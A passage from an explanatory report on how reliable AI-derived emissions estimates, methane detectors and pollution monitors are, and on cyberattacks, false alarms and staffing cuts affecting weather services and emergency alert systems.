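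Climate TRACE's method for roads starts from ordinary colour images. *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and Dass, 2026) describes how two neural networks, trained on US traffic counts, predict the daily traffic on each stretch of road. The method then calculates emissions from the distance driven and the fuel used per mile. If 10,000 cars a day drive along a 2-mile road, they cover 20,000 miles. At Climate TRACE's figure of 20.9 miles per gallon and 8.78 kg of carbon dioxide per gallon of petrol, they emit about 8.4 tonnes a day. At 27.2 miles per gallon, the typical figure in a rival inventory, they would emit 6.5 tonnes. An accurate traffic prediction can therefore still give the wrong emissions if the fuel economy figure is wrong.

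### False alarms and missed leaks

Large methane leaks are rare, so, as with earthquake alarms, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Testing a detector on selected images can hide this problem. In *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025) describe a detector they built for the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). On small image tiles, most of them near known leaks or industrial sites, about 80% of the pixels it marked as methane were correct. They then ran it on 200 complete satellite scenes, each about 75 km across, 105 of which contained known plumes. It found 207 plumes, missed 104 and raised 1,501 false alarms. The full scenes contained cities, rivers and mountains the model had rarely seen in training.

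The results in daily use were similar. Over 11 months, the detector found 2,851 leaks that analysts confirmed and missed 1,076 that analysts found without it. Analysts rejected 28,738 of its alerts, so about one reviewed alert in 11 was real. They had not yet reviewed about 113,000 other alerts. The detector missed 37% of leaks from coal, compared with 21% of those from oil and gas. Many coal mines are in mountains, where plumes have different shapes, and the training data contained few of them. The true miss rate is probably higher, because these figures leave out leaks that both the detector and the analysts missed.

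UNEP uses a second model for images from the Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites, which record far fewer wavelengths but photograph most places every few days. Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for methane detection*, tested it on 43,529 images from 2024 that contained 1,813 plumes. The table shows the results at two settings. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming no image held more than one plume.

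| Confidence required for an alert | Plumes found | False alarms among images with no plume | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 8% | About 30% |
| 0.98 | 58% | 1% | About 70% |

These tests assume the analysts' own labels are correct. Controlled releases, in which researchers release a known amount of gas as a satellite passes, are a more independent test. The model detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour but only 5 of 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour, and it raised no false alarms. Its results are therefore much more reliable for confirming a large leak than for ruling out a small one.

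Batchu, Conserva and colleagues (2026) report in *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* that Google's methane detector for EMIT found five of seven controlled releases. They trained it on 3.6 million simulated plumes, and it found 84% of the plumes that NASA's analysts had labelled in a set of test images. When they ran it on 20,000 images in which NASA expected few plumes, it reported 1,513, of which 355 had the spectral pattern of methane. The other 1,158 amount to about one doubtful detection per 17 images, though some may be real, since nobody has a complete list of the world's leaks.

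### What human review adds

UNEP has at least two analysts independently check each detection that the AI flags, according to a UNEP publication cited in Jamaica Gleaner's *Earth Today* (2026). Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues describe a third check before UNEP notifies a government or company. Analysts compare the suspected plume with the wind, with known wells and pipelines, and with earlier images of the same place. Earlier images help because a false plume caused by a pale rock usually persists from one month to the next.

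Analysts also find leaks the models miss. Across the whole system, AI had flagged 80–85% of confirmed detections before expert review, according to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), so people found the remaining 15–20%. The model and its code are public, and UNEP IMEO, the UNEP observatory that runs the alert system, warns other users that they must validate every positive result. If a company or campaign group published the raw output, most of its accusations would be false.

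Human reviewers also make errors. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, three reviewers must accept a plume in turn before it is published. Růžička, Thompson and colleagues suspected that reviewers looked hardest where they had found leaks before, so they built an automatic detector with an extra physical check. It compares the light inside a suspected plume with the light just outside it and checks whether the difference matches methane's absorption across many wavelengths. Ground that only resembles a plume in shape usually fails this check.

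Růžička and colleagues ran this detector on two years of archived data and inspected its 646 most confident detections. Reviewers had already labelled 399 of them. Of the other 247, the team judged 157 to be real plumes that the reviewers had missed, rejected 37 and could not decide on 53. They conclude that human review may have missed at least 25% of large plumes. The same team built the detector and judged its detections, so the figure needs an independent check.

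In its first three months of daily use in 2026, the detector sent 43 correct alerts, one incorrect one and two that were unclear. It limits false alerts by ignoring small or ambiguous plumes, a compromise that a regulator may prefer. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) recommends a strict setting for regulatory reports, where every detection has to be defensible, and a sensitive one for screening. The sensitive setting kept 21 of 22 known plumes but also produced 8 false positives.

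### The dispute over city traffic

Gurney, Aslam and Dass compared Climate TRACE's traffic emissions with Vulcan, an inventory from Gurney's own laboratory at Northern Arizona University. Vulcan starts from county figures that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates from vehicle registrations, speeds and fuel. The table gives 2021 totals in millions of tonnes of carbon. The two versions cover different sets of urban areas, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

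| Climate TRACE data | Climate TRACE | Vulcan | Difference from Vulcan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, published 2024 | 222.7 | 125.7 | 77% higher |
| Second version, published 2025 | 113.4 | 232.7 | 51% lower |
| Second version without its scaling factor | 348.3 | 232.7 | 50% higher |

The study became known for a difference of 70%, which is easy to misread. Gurney and colleagues divide each difference by the average of the two estimates:

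relative difference = (Climate TRACE − Vulcan) / average of the two

By this measure, estimates of 48 tonnes in one inventory and 100 in the other for the same city differ by 70%, although the lower figure is 52% below the higher one.

Gurney and colleagues trace most of the shortfall to a scaling step in the second version, in which Climate TRACE multiplied all its traffic predictions by 0.3255 to make them agree with a global database of national emissions. Before this step, the predicted distance driven was on average only about 11% above Vulcan's. The largest error thus came from adjusting the AI's predictions afterward, though the researchers also blame the machine-learning model in their abstract. A previous comparison of US power plants also found that AI had a limited role. Climate TRACE had used it for under 4% of the plants and a simpler method for the rest.

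Climate TRACE (2026) replied three days after publication, saying that the study used data from a two-month period when Climate TRACE's city figures contained a bug. The bug appeared in a late March 2025 release, and Climate TRACE published corrected data that May and recorded the change in its public log. It says its city figures have since differed from Vulcan's by an average of 6–7%, and that the two inventories agree within 1.4% at county and national level. It also complains that the researchers did not contact it about their results, but Gurney and colleagues write that the Climate TRACE team did not answer several inquiries about its methods.

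The reply is a good reason not to apply the 70% figure to current data, but it does not explain what the bug was. If the bug was the scaling factor, removing that factor would have left the estimates 50% too high, so Climate TRACE must have changed something else as well. Climate TRACE calculated the 6–7% figure itself, and agreement with Vulcan would not prove either inventory right. Vulcan has an estimated uncertainty of about 14%, and both inventories use US traffic counts and the same public road map. The traffic model is harder to check outside the United States because Climate TRACE trained it only on American roads.

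### Falsified pollution monitors

Many factories and power stations have continuous monitors in their chimneys that send readings to a regulator. A false setting can distort these readings as much as a broken sensor can. In May 2026, inspectors in the Chinese city of Zibo found that a gas boiler's monitor had been reporting nitrogen oxides about 90% too low, according to the news site 半岛网's copy of the penalty decision, *在线监测数据失真 淄博临淄聚发化工有限公司被淄博市生态环境局罚款 2 万元* (2026).

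Operators could make exhaust look cleaner by diluting it with air, so monitors convert each reading to a standard amount of air:

reported value = measured value × actual air ratio / standard air ratio

The standard ratio for this type of boiler is 1.2, but the inspectors photographed a setting of 12, which makes every reported value one tenth of the correct one. A missing decimal point would explain the error. The authority fined the company 20,000 yuan for failing to follow monitoring rules and did not find any intent to deceive, so this was a fault. The inspectors discovered it by chance while following up a lead about other pollutants.

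Other cases were deliberate. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the inlets of automatic monitors that measured air quality in the city, not chimney gases. The yarn filtered out dust and lowered the readings. A court convicted the officials in 2017 of damaging a computer information system. *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* compares local governments' readings with those from US diplomatic posts between 2015 and 2017, and points to a motive for misreporting, since poor environmental results can keep local leaders from being promoted.

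Fraud also affects samples taken by hand. A monitoring company in Chongqing issued 167 false reports between 2021 and 2023, according to 凤凰网's *重庆一公司伪造167份监测报告，三人获刑！* (2026). Its staff visited the sites but swapped or diluted samples and changed the clocks on instruments. Investigators compared the claimed sampling times with motorway records, factory gate logs and phone data. China's environment minister said in September 2026 that fraud by monitoring agencies remains a serious problem, according to Global Times' *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026).

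The effect of falsified emissions readings on an AI model depends on which power stations falsify them. Suppose a model learns to estimate emissions from satellite images of the stations, with monitor readings as the correct answers. If 20% of otherwise similar stations report half their true emissions, the model's estimates for all of them will be 10% too low, or 90 tonnes for a station that emits 100. The false reports can still be detected, because 50 tonnes is far below the model's estimate. However, if every station in one province falsifies its readings and the model can recognize the province from the landscape, it learns to produce low estimates there that match the false reports.

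Even without AI, false readings can distort the estimates for plants that have no monitor. *Air pollution emissions from Chinese power plants* describes an inventory built from the national monitoring network. For plants outside the network, the inventory uses average concentrations from similar plants in similar regions, so a group of falsely low readings would lower those estimates too. The methane detectors are less exposed to this kind of fraud because they are trained on images and analysts' labels instead of companies' reports.

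### The car that recognized a test

Volkswagen falsified emissions results without tampering with the measuring equipment. In September 2015, the EPA accused the company of equipping diesel cars with software that detected official laboratory tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software, and it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

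The laboratory instruments were accurate, so checking their readings would not have revealed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions with portable equipment while driving them on ordinary roads.

A model trained on the laboratory results would have learned how the cars behave in a laboratory. Suppose 10% of a city's cars emit 20 times the legal limit on the road, while the rest emit exactly the limit. The average is:

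0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 times the limit

The model would predict 1. More laboratory tests would only increase its confidence, and it would score excellently on tests not used to train it. Its developers need some measurements taken under conditions that the manufacturer cannot predict. Satellites do not always provide these, because most follow predictable orbits and an operator could in principle release gas between passes.

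### Altered satellite images

Researchers have shown many times that adversarial perturbations can mislead models that interpret satellite images. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) presents FogFool, which adds computed patterns resembling natural fog to the images. The patterns misled models that label scenes, succeeding up to about 84% of the time against models other than the one used to compute them, and still worked after the images were compressed. *GeoThreat* (2026) reviews similar attacks on models that find objects or outline areas, and adds an attack on models that describe images in words.

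None of this research tests an emissions estimate, and there appears to be no published attack on a methane detector or on Climate TRACE's models. The results are most relevant to Climate TRACE's road model, which uses the same kind of colour image. But the road model predicts a traffic figure instead of choosing a label, and an attacker would have to alter many images to change a city's total. A fake methane plume would need the right pattern across many infrared wavelengths as well as the right shape. Software can simulate this, as Google did when it made millions of plumes for training, but an attacker would also need access to the satellite data before analysts received them.

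A second satellite would not necessarily expose a forged image. On 21 February 2026, EMIT recorded a very large methane leak, which NASA's automatic detector reported three days later. An image of the site from another satellite on 27 February showed no plume. The leak had probably stopped, but the two images alone could not rule out that the first was forged.

### How errors turn into money and policy

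A false storm warning is obvious within days because the storm does not arrive, but no similar event reveals a wrong emissions estimate. Climate TRACE found its own bug within weeks, but the Chongqing company issued false reports for more than two years, and Volkswagen sold the affected cars in the United States for about six years. Until a wrong figure is discovered, people can base many decisions on it. Gurney and colleagues report that Boeing, Tesla and General Motors use Climate TRACE's data.

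A small error in an emissions estimate can cause a much larger error in carbon credits, because a project earns credits for the difference between two estimates. Suppose a landfill emitted the equivalent of 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year before a project and emits 8,000 tonnes after it, so the project should earn 2,000 credits. If the second estimate is 10% too low, at 7,200 tonnes, the project receives 2,800 credits, which is 40% too many. Buyers can then count 800 tonnes of reductions that never happened against their own emissions.

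A constant error does less harm for some purposes. If an inventory shows every city's traffic emissions at half their true level each year, it still gives the right percentage change and the right ranking. Even in the disputed data, Climate TRACE's and Vulcan's city figures were almost perfectly correlated (0.99). But a city that used the low figures to divide its budget between transport and buildings would spend too little on transport, and a penalty charged per tonne would be half what it should be. Correcting the method without recalculating earlier years would then make the city's traffic emissions appear to double.

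## Cyberattacks on weather services, research computers and alert channels

In most known cyberattacks on weather services and warning systems, the attackers stole information or stopped a service from working, rather than putting false numbers into a record, as someone does by tampering with a thermometer or a chimney monitor.

In an intrusion, someone enters a computer system without permission. Warnings may continue as usual while the intruder copies files, but the same access could also let them delete or change data. Ransomware makes an organisation's files unreadable by encrypting them, and the attackers then demand money for the key. A warning service hit by ransomware may be unable to send anything until it has rebuilt its computers. A denial-of-service attack floods a service with traffic, usually without a break-in, and the service tends to recover when the traffic stops. In a hijacked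 broadcast, the attacker takes control of a radio transmitter, siren or phone app and sends a false warning through it.

### Break-ins at weather services

In late September 2014, hackers entered the network of the US agency NOAA through a web server that connected to many of its other computers, as Scuiletti reported in *Chinese hackers breach U.S. weather system* (2014). They compromised four websites. NOAA's security staff then sealed off data used in aviation, shipping and disaster planning. Satellite data stopped in October, and the website of the National Ice Center, which monitors ice for ships, was down for more than a week. At the time, officials said only that they were doing "unscheduled maintenance", according to Security Magazine's *U.S. Weather System Hacked* (2014).

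A NOAA spokesman said that the attack "did not prevent us from delivering forecasts to the public". The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General described an interruption of services that supply "essential data for weather forecasts and warnings" in *Successful Cyber Attack Highlights Longstanding Deficiencies in NOAA's IT Security Program* (2016). The forecasts continued, but a two-day loss of satellite data made the long-range ones slightly less accurate. This appears to be the only publicly known case in which a cyberattack worsened weather forecasts. The forecasts worsened because observations were missing, and there was no sign that anyone had altered them. The main European and Canadian centres also use NOAA's data in their forecast models, so a longer gap could have affected forecasts abroad.

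The evidence about who hacked NOAA is second-hand. According to SecurityWeek, Frank Wolf, a member of Congress, said NOAA had told him that "it was a hack and it was China", but NOAA would not discuss who was responsible. The agency also would not say whether the hackers had removed anything or left malicious software behind. The cause is better documented. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that NOAA had left an application exposed, and that the attacker reached further systems because the agency had put off access controls required since 2006.

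In December 2015 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that hackers had entered the systems of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology and perhaps those of other government agencies (summarised in Hackett, 2015). ABC's sources blamed China, which denied involvement. The bureau owned one of the country's most powerful supercomputers and sent information to many other agencies, so a spy might have wanted both its data and a way into their networks. In October 2016 the Australian Cyber Security Centre confirmed the intrusion and attributed it to a foreign intelligence service, without naming the country. Investigators found that the intruder had searched for documents and copied an unknown number of them. There are no reports that the intruder changed or interrupted any forecasts.

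The most destructive attack on a weather organisation may have taken place in Russia, but nearly all the information about it comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. In January 2024 Ukraine's military intelligence service announced that a volunteer group called BO Team had attacked the far eastern branch of Planeta, the Russian state centre that receives and processes weather satellite data. It said the hackers had destroyed 280 servers and two petabytes of data, which is as much as the headquarters of Germany's weather service receives in 250 days of observations, at eight terabytes a day.

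No independent source appears to have confirmed these figures, and Ukraine had an obvious reason to overstate the damage. Planeta also has other branches, which may hold copies of some of the data, but it is unclear how much. The damage is less certain than in NOAA's case, although here a government publicly credited a particular group with the attack. If the only copy of an old satellite record disappeared, the loss would be permanent because past weather cannot be measured again. This would affect climate researchers more than forecasters, who mainly need current observations.

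### Stolen logins at European supercomputers

In May 2020, intruders forced the closure of supercomputers across Europe. The operators of ARCHER, the British national research supercomputer in Edinburgh, disabled access on 11 May after finding that someone had broken into its login computers. Centres in Germany and Switzerland closed their machines to outside users within days. ARCHER's main users included climate scientists, who could not run simulations on it for more than a week.

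The attackers used stolen login details. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so an intruder who takes over one account can sometimes use it to get into the next centre. This explains why centres in different countries closed at nearly the same time. ARCHER's operators made every user replace their passwords and login keys before they reopened it.

The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, described two sets of incidents, possibly by different attackers. In one, the attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, so they had little reason to touch anyone's research. The purpose of the other is less clear. Some of the affected centres supported research on COVID-19, which led to speculation about spying, but no government or centre has publicly identified the attackers.

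Nobody reported altered climate results, but tampering would have been hard to rule out. A large simulation produces far more numbers than a person can inspect, and an intruder with a researcher's login can usually change whatever that researcher can. The missing friction in the ICON model went unnoticed for almost ten years although its developers had access to the code, and a deliberate change of the same size might have gone unnoticed for as long.

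### The ransomware attack on CodeRED

The most disruptive known attack on a US alert channel hit OnSolve CodeRED, a commercial service that police forces, cities and counties used to warn residents who had signed up. According to the company's investigation, summarised by St. Mary's County Government in *CodeRED Emergency Notification System Incident* (2026), a criminal group entered the system as early as 31 October 2025 and released ransomware on 10 November. Customers lost access the same day. Local governments in 15 states issued notices about the incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System*. Cities around St. Louis could not use CodeRED to send tornado warnings to residents' phones, as Dissent (2025) relayed in *Cyberattack disables Onsolve Code Red emergency alert system across St. Louis region*.

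The attack did not affect the national Emergency Alert System, which interrupts radio and television. But many authorities also used CodeRED to reach the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), the federal gateway for Wireless Emergency Alerts. These alerts go to every compatible phone in an area without any sign-up. Each authority has a digital certificate that IPAWS uses to check that its messages are genuine. If the criminals had obtained these certificates, they might have been able to send false alerts to whole counties. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs IPAWS, therefore cut off the authorities that used CodeRED, even though this made missed warnings more likely.

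The local effects depended on whether an authority had another way to access IPAWS. The table draws on three authorities' notices: Stanton County Emergency Management Agency's *Local Wireless Emergency Alerts Are Unavailable* (2025), Muller's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025) for Beltrami County, and the City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025).

| Authority | Could it still issue its own wireless alerts? | What else it planned to use |
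|---|---|---|
| Stanton County, Nebraska | No, until it moved to another platform | Sirens, local media, social media, sheriff and fire crews |
| Beltrami County, Minnesota | Yes, through the state, but more slowly | Broadcast alerts, Facebook, county website |
| Fort Worth, Texas | Yes, through backup arrangements | City websites, local media, social media |

Warnings from the National Weather Service still reached phones in Stanton County. Residents would have received a tornado warning, but the county could not have sent them a message about which road to use or which streets to evacuate. Kerr County, Texas, where floods had killed more than 100 people that July, told residents to keep federal alerts switched on while CodeRED was down, according to KSAT (2025). Nobody appears to have linked a death or injury to the outage, perhaps partly because November usually has fewer severe storms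 than spring.

Recovery took weeks to months. Crisis24, the company behind CodeRED, abandoned the damaged platform and moved customers to a new one it had already been building, as CyberScoop reported in *Crisis24 shuts down emergency notification system in wake of ransomware attack*. Weld County, Colorado, could send alerts again by 16 December, 36 days after the attack, according to the county's *Crisis24 to serve as emergency notification system for residents* (2025). Long Beach, California, announced the return of its system on 26 February, 108 days after the attack, in *Alert Long Beach Emergency Notification System Restored on New Secure Platform* (2026). St. Mary's County, Maryland, switched to another supplier, and the sheriff of Douglas County, Colorado, ended his office's CodeRED contract.

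Some people could miss warnings even after the outage ended. Crisis24 rebuilt its user list from a backup dated 31 March 2025, so some accounts were missing. A family that signed up in August, after the Texas floods, might not be in the new system, and would have no reason to sign up again until a warning failed to arrive.

The company did not say who had attacked it. A criminal group called Inc Ransom claimed responsibility on 22 November, and the claim is credible. The group said it had gained access on 1 November and encrypted files on 10 November, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Disrupts Local Emergency Alert System Across US*. Investigators dated the first access to 31 October, in findings made public in February. The group also published files that Crisis24 acknowledged might come from CodeRED. No similar evidence supports the group's claim that the company had offered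 to pay only $100,000.

CodeRED and its customers gave conflicting accounts of what data was stolen. In November, customers warned residents that the thieves had taken names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. In February, CodeRED said its investigators had found a tool for transferring data but no evidence confirming that anyone had used it to take data out. It said the exposed information was limited to usernames, phone numbers, encrypted passwords and old passwords that had stopped working in 2015. The lack of evidence is hard to reconcile with the published files, which must have been copied from the system. Under either account, passwords were exposed, so residents who had used the same password elsewhere had good reason to change it.

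### False alarms through hijacked channels

Attackers who hijack an alert channel can send false warnings without understanding the weather. In February 2013, hackers broke into the emergency alert equipment of television stations in Montana and Michigan and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. Few viewers probably believed it, but the hackers could have used the same equipment to send a false tornado or flood warning, which would have been much more convincing.

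Dallas had a more serious case on the night of 7 April 2017, when somebody set off the city's 156 emergency sirens, which mainly warn of tornadoes. The sirens sounded on and off for more than an hour before technicians shut the system down, which left the city without working sirens until staff could safely switch them back on. About 4,400 people called the emergency number, many to ask what was happening, so callers with real emergencies had to wait longer.

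In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting, issued a public notice after intruders took over the audio of radio stations in Texas and Virginia and played offensive messages and fake emergency alert tones. According to the security company Claroty, the stations had not properly secured the equipment that carries sound from the studio to the transmitter. Each misuse of the tones makes them less effective at getting people to stop and listen.

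Outside the United States, the clearest cases concern air-raid warnings in the conflict between Israel and Iran. They matter for weather warnings because cities use similar sirens, loudspeakers and apps for both. In June 2022, rocket sirens sounded in Jerusalem and Eilat when there was no attack. Israeli authorities said the false signal came from municipal alert systems, not the army's, and that Iran was suspected, according to JNS's *Iranian hack likely set off sirens in Jerusalem, Eilat, say cyber-security experts* (2022). In January 2025, a group that Claroty links to Iran's intelligence ministry played fake sirens in about 20 Israeli kindergartens by breaking into the central system that a supplier used to manage all their loudspeakers.

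Iranians also received false messages as air strikes hit Tehran on 28 February 2026. BadeSaba, a prayer-time app with more than five million downloads, sent notifications that read "Help has arrived!" and called for a people's army. The security firm Flashpoint concluded that someone had compromised the app (Gerut, 2026). Notifications from an unofficial app like this appear on the same screens as official warnings, and in a crisis people may act on whichever message reaches them first.

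Stopping a siren during an attack would be more dangerous than setting off a false alarm. On 30 March 2026 the Iranian-linked group CyberAv3ngers claimed to have stopped Israeli sirens from sounding during a missile attack, and it posted its own video as proof. Israeli authorities have not confirmed this, and researchers warned in Bloomberg Government's *Iran War Puts Companies, Infrastructure on Cyber Threat Alert* (2026) that Iranian-linked groups have a history of exaggerating their attacks. The claim may have been useful to the group even if it was false, because if people stop trusting the sirens, some may ignore a real warning and others may feel unsafe even when no siren sounds.

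### The outages of June 2026

Two US warning services failed within three days in June 2026, as a dangerous heat dome was building over the eastern half of the country. On 26 June, customers lost access to Everbridge, a commercial platform that thousands of cities and counties use to send alerts. On 28 June, the National Weather Service's website went down while Colorado faced critical fire weather. A pro-Iran group called 313 Team claimed responsibility for both outages. It had spent months claiming denial-of-service attacks on companies such as eBay and Spotify.

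The table separates the group's claims from what the operators and officials confirmed. It draws on Threat Beat's *With heat dome bearing down on U.S., pro-Iran hackers claim attack* (2026) and on Everbridge's notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Service disruption* (2026).

| Outage | What 313 Team claimed | What operators and officials confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Everbridge, 26–27 June | It shut down the website, disabled the login page and prevented "any urgent alerts" | Customers could not reach the user interface for about 17 hours. The notice named no cause |
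| National Weather Service website, 28 June | It disrupted the website and the service's internal infrastructure | The website was down. The local office that announced this named no cause |

The group's claim about urgent alerts was false for at least one city. Washington, D.C.'s emergency agency said it could still send Wireless Emergency Alerts for immediate threats to life, though it had lost AlertDC, the Everbridge-based service that texts and emails subscribers about severe weather, school closures and power cuts. Unlike Stanton County in November, Washington could evidently reach the federal gateway without the failed platform. San Francisco asked residents to follow its WhatsApp channel instead.

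Everbridge may also have understated the effect. The company said that the problem was limited to customers' access to the interface, but when it announced the repair it said it had processed "all backlog alerts", which means that some messages had been waiting. A delay of several hours is a nuisance for a school closure notice, but a flood warning that arrives the next morning is too late to be useful.

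The group's claim to have caused the Everbridge outage is weak evidence, because anyone could have made it after reading Washington's agency's announcement of the outage on Facebook shortly before. The timing of the weather website's outage is more informative. Users began to report trouble shortly before 9 a.m., and the group announced its attack at 10:14. It said the attack would last half an hour, then extended it twice, and the site stayed unreliable. This fits the group's claim, although someone who was only watching the site could also have predicted that the trouble would continue for a while. The group announced the second extension, of two hours, at 12:32, but the site was working again by 1:45. Either the service's technicians had found a way to block the traffic, or the group had less control than it pretended.

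MazeBolt's *2026 June DDoS Attacks* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the group's role in the Everbridge outage. Either a denial-of-service attack or a technical fault could explain what users saw in both cases. Attacking a website would not require access to any forecast. The weather service could have sent warnings by other routes, such as weather radio, but people used to checking the website may not have known where else to look.

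Outages in November 2026 showed how readily people suspect an attack. Microsoft's email service failed for a day, a telecommunications fault stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, and a large bank had trouble with payments, while floods hit California and Florida. *Major Cities Update Emergency Advice as Mass Outages, Weather Events Hit US* (Skinner, 2026) and CBS News (2026) reported that officials said the failures were separate and saw "no indication" of coordinated cyberattacks. If 313 Team had claimed responsibility for one of these failures within an hour, its claim would have looked much like the one about Everbridge.

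### Whether an attack has changed an AI forecast

No publicly known attack has altered an AI weather model or its forecasts, except in experiments that researchers ran on their own copies. The 2014 attack on NOAA hit websites and data feeds, years before the agency ran an AI weather model. Arif and colleagues cite it as evidence that the threat to forecasting models is tangible, but it shows only that outsiders have reached the networks through which a major weather service handles its observations. An attacker who wanted to falsify a forecast could start in the same way.

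The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because some attacks are much easier to notice than others. Ransomware announces itself with a demand for money, and everyone can see that a website is down. Someone who altered a forecast would try to keep it secret. Suppose that there had been five such attacks, and that each had a 20% chance of becoming public. The chance that none of them would be known today is:

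0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So even if five attacks had succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that the public record would look as it does. With 20 successful attacks, the chance would be about 1%. The record is good evidence against frequent tampering if the guess of 20% is roughly right, but it can't rule out a few cases.

The attackers' motives are another reason to think such attacks are rare. The criminals who attacked CodeRED wanted a ransom, the intruders in Australia copied documents, and 313 Team wanted publicity. None of them would have gained much from a subtly wrong forecast. A gambler or an energy trader might, but the suspected tampering with the Paris thermometer suggests that such people look for the data that is easiest to change. So far that has been sensor readings, which take far less skill to falsify than a forecast model's output.

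### AI tools that find software flaws

AI is more likely to affect these services first through the ordinary software around the forecast. AI models can now search programs for security flaws much faster than people can. Threat Beat (2026) reported in June that officials gave this as the main reason for a new plan, saying such models had "radically accelerated the ability to discover vulnerabilities in critical software applications".

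Attackers and defenders can use the same tools to find software flaws, so the advantage depends on whether someone repairs the flaws before an attacker finds them. Suppose an alert program contains 20 flaws and an AI tool can find 16 of them. If the developer runs the tool before release and corrects all 16, an attacker with the same tool finds nothing new. But if the program runs on old equipment that nobody maintains, the attacker can find all 16 and use them to break in.

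Even a corrected flaw remains dangerous until each operator installs the correction, and publishing a correction also tells attackers where to look. A service is exposed for this long:

days exposed = days until the operator installs the correction − days until an attacker can use the flaw

The table assumes, for illustration, that AI cuts the attacker's time from 30 days to 2.

| Operator installs the correction after | Days exposed if the attacker needs 30 days | Days exposed if the attacker needs 2 days |
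|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 40 days | 10 | 38 |
| 365 days | 335 | 363 |

AI makes the most difference to the middle operator, whose monthly routine used to be nearly good enough. It makes little difference to the fastest operator or to the slowest, who was already exposed for most of the year. Many alert channels probably belong in the middle or last row. The manufacturer of the loudspeaker equipment in CyberAv3ngers' video has fixed the flaw that the group claimed to exploit, but Claroty notes that owners must install the update by hand and that many devices may still lack it. A county with sirens on 50 poles may need to send a technician to each one. The operator of a central platform such as Everbridge can fix its software once for all customers, but one successful attack on the platform can also affect all of them.

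Better flaw-finding would have helped more against some of the attacks already described than others. The auditors found that NOAA's methods for detecting flaws in its web applications were inadequate, so an AI tool might have found the exposed application before the hackers did. But it would not have put in place the access controls that the agency had postponed for eight years. The intruders at the European supercomputers logged in with stolen details and may not have needed a software flaw to get in, and a denial-of-service attack needs only enough traffic to overwhelm its target.

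How fast attackers move after breaking in may matter as much as how they get in. The security company Anomali reported in *Iran-Israel Conflict Enters Sixth Month* (2026) that AI agents were carrying out multi-step intrusions on their own, leaving defenders minutes to respond instead of days. Anomali sells security products and benefits from alarm, and no AI agent is known to have attacked a weather service or an alert channel. But in the CodeRED case, the criminals had access for ten days before they released the ransomware, and somebody could have noticed them and shut them out at any point in that time. An attacker who needed only minutes would leave a small county's emergency office, or its supplier, almost no chance to do so.

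## How lack of staff and money creates weaknesses

A weather service that is short of staff or money usually keeps issuing forecasts but cuts back on work that nobody misses at first, such as installing software updates, visiting instruments and testing spare equipment. The resulting weaknesses may go unnoticed until something breaks or somebody attacks.

Staffing one forecasting desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. That requires 4.2 people at 40 hours each, or about five once they take leave and attend training. An office with ten forecasters can run two such desks. If three leave, it can run only one, and the forecaster on duty at 3 a.m. has no colleague to ask whether a model's prediction looks wrong.

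Missing instruments make the remaining ones easier to abuse. In the earlier example, a short forecast gives 18 °C and a tampered sensor reads 22 °C. If n honest neighbours read 18 °C and everything is equally uncertain, then:

error in the estimate = 4 °C / (n + 2)

One false reading causes an error of 0.36 °C with nine neighbours, 0.67 °C with four, and 2 °C with none. If a service loses five of the nine neighbours, the effect of a false reading nearly doubles, even though the service's security is unchanged.

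### Fewer forecasters and missing balloons in the United States

The National Weather Service lost about 564 of its 4,369 employees, or 13%, between January and April 2025, according to *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025), a report by the inspector general of NOAA's parent department. Later accounts, such as CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026), put the loss at about 15%. NOAA as a whole shrank from 12,441 employees to 9,984 during 2025, according to EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026). The inspector general had already reported in earlier years that the service struggled to attract and keep technical staff, and the cuts made this problem worse.

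Some forecast offices no longer had enough staff to operate 24 hours a day. The National Weather Service sent staff from elsewhere to fill in and obtained permission to hire 450 people. By June 2026 it had hired about 274 but still had over 300 fewer staff than at the start of 2025, according to *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins* (Harvey, 2026). The loss is greater than the headcount suggests because many of those who left had decades of experience, including technicians who maintained the radars, while most of the new posts are entry-level.

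The smaller group of meteorologists who advise air traffic controllers had 69 members, below its cap of 81, according to AVweb's *GAO Flags Urgent Aviation Meteorologist Shortage*, and aviation officials were considering arrangements with as few as 64. GAO, Congress's auditor, told the Federal Aviation Administration to identify the risks and act urgently, but the agency had not done so by June 2026.

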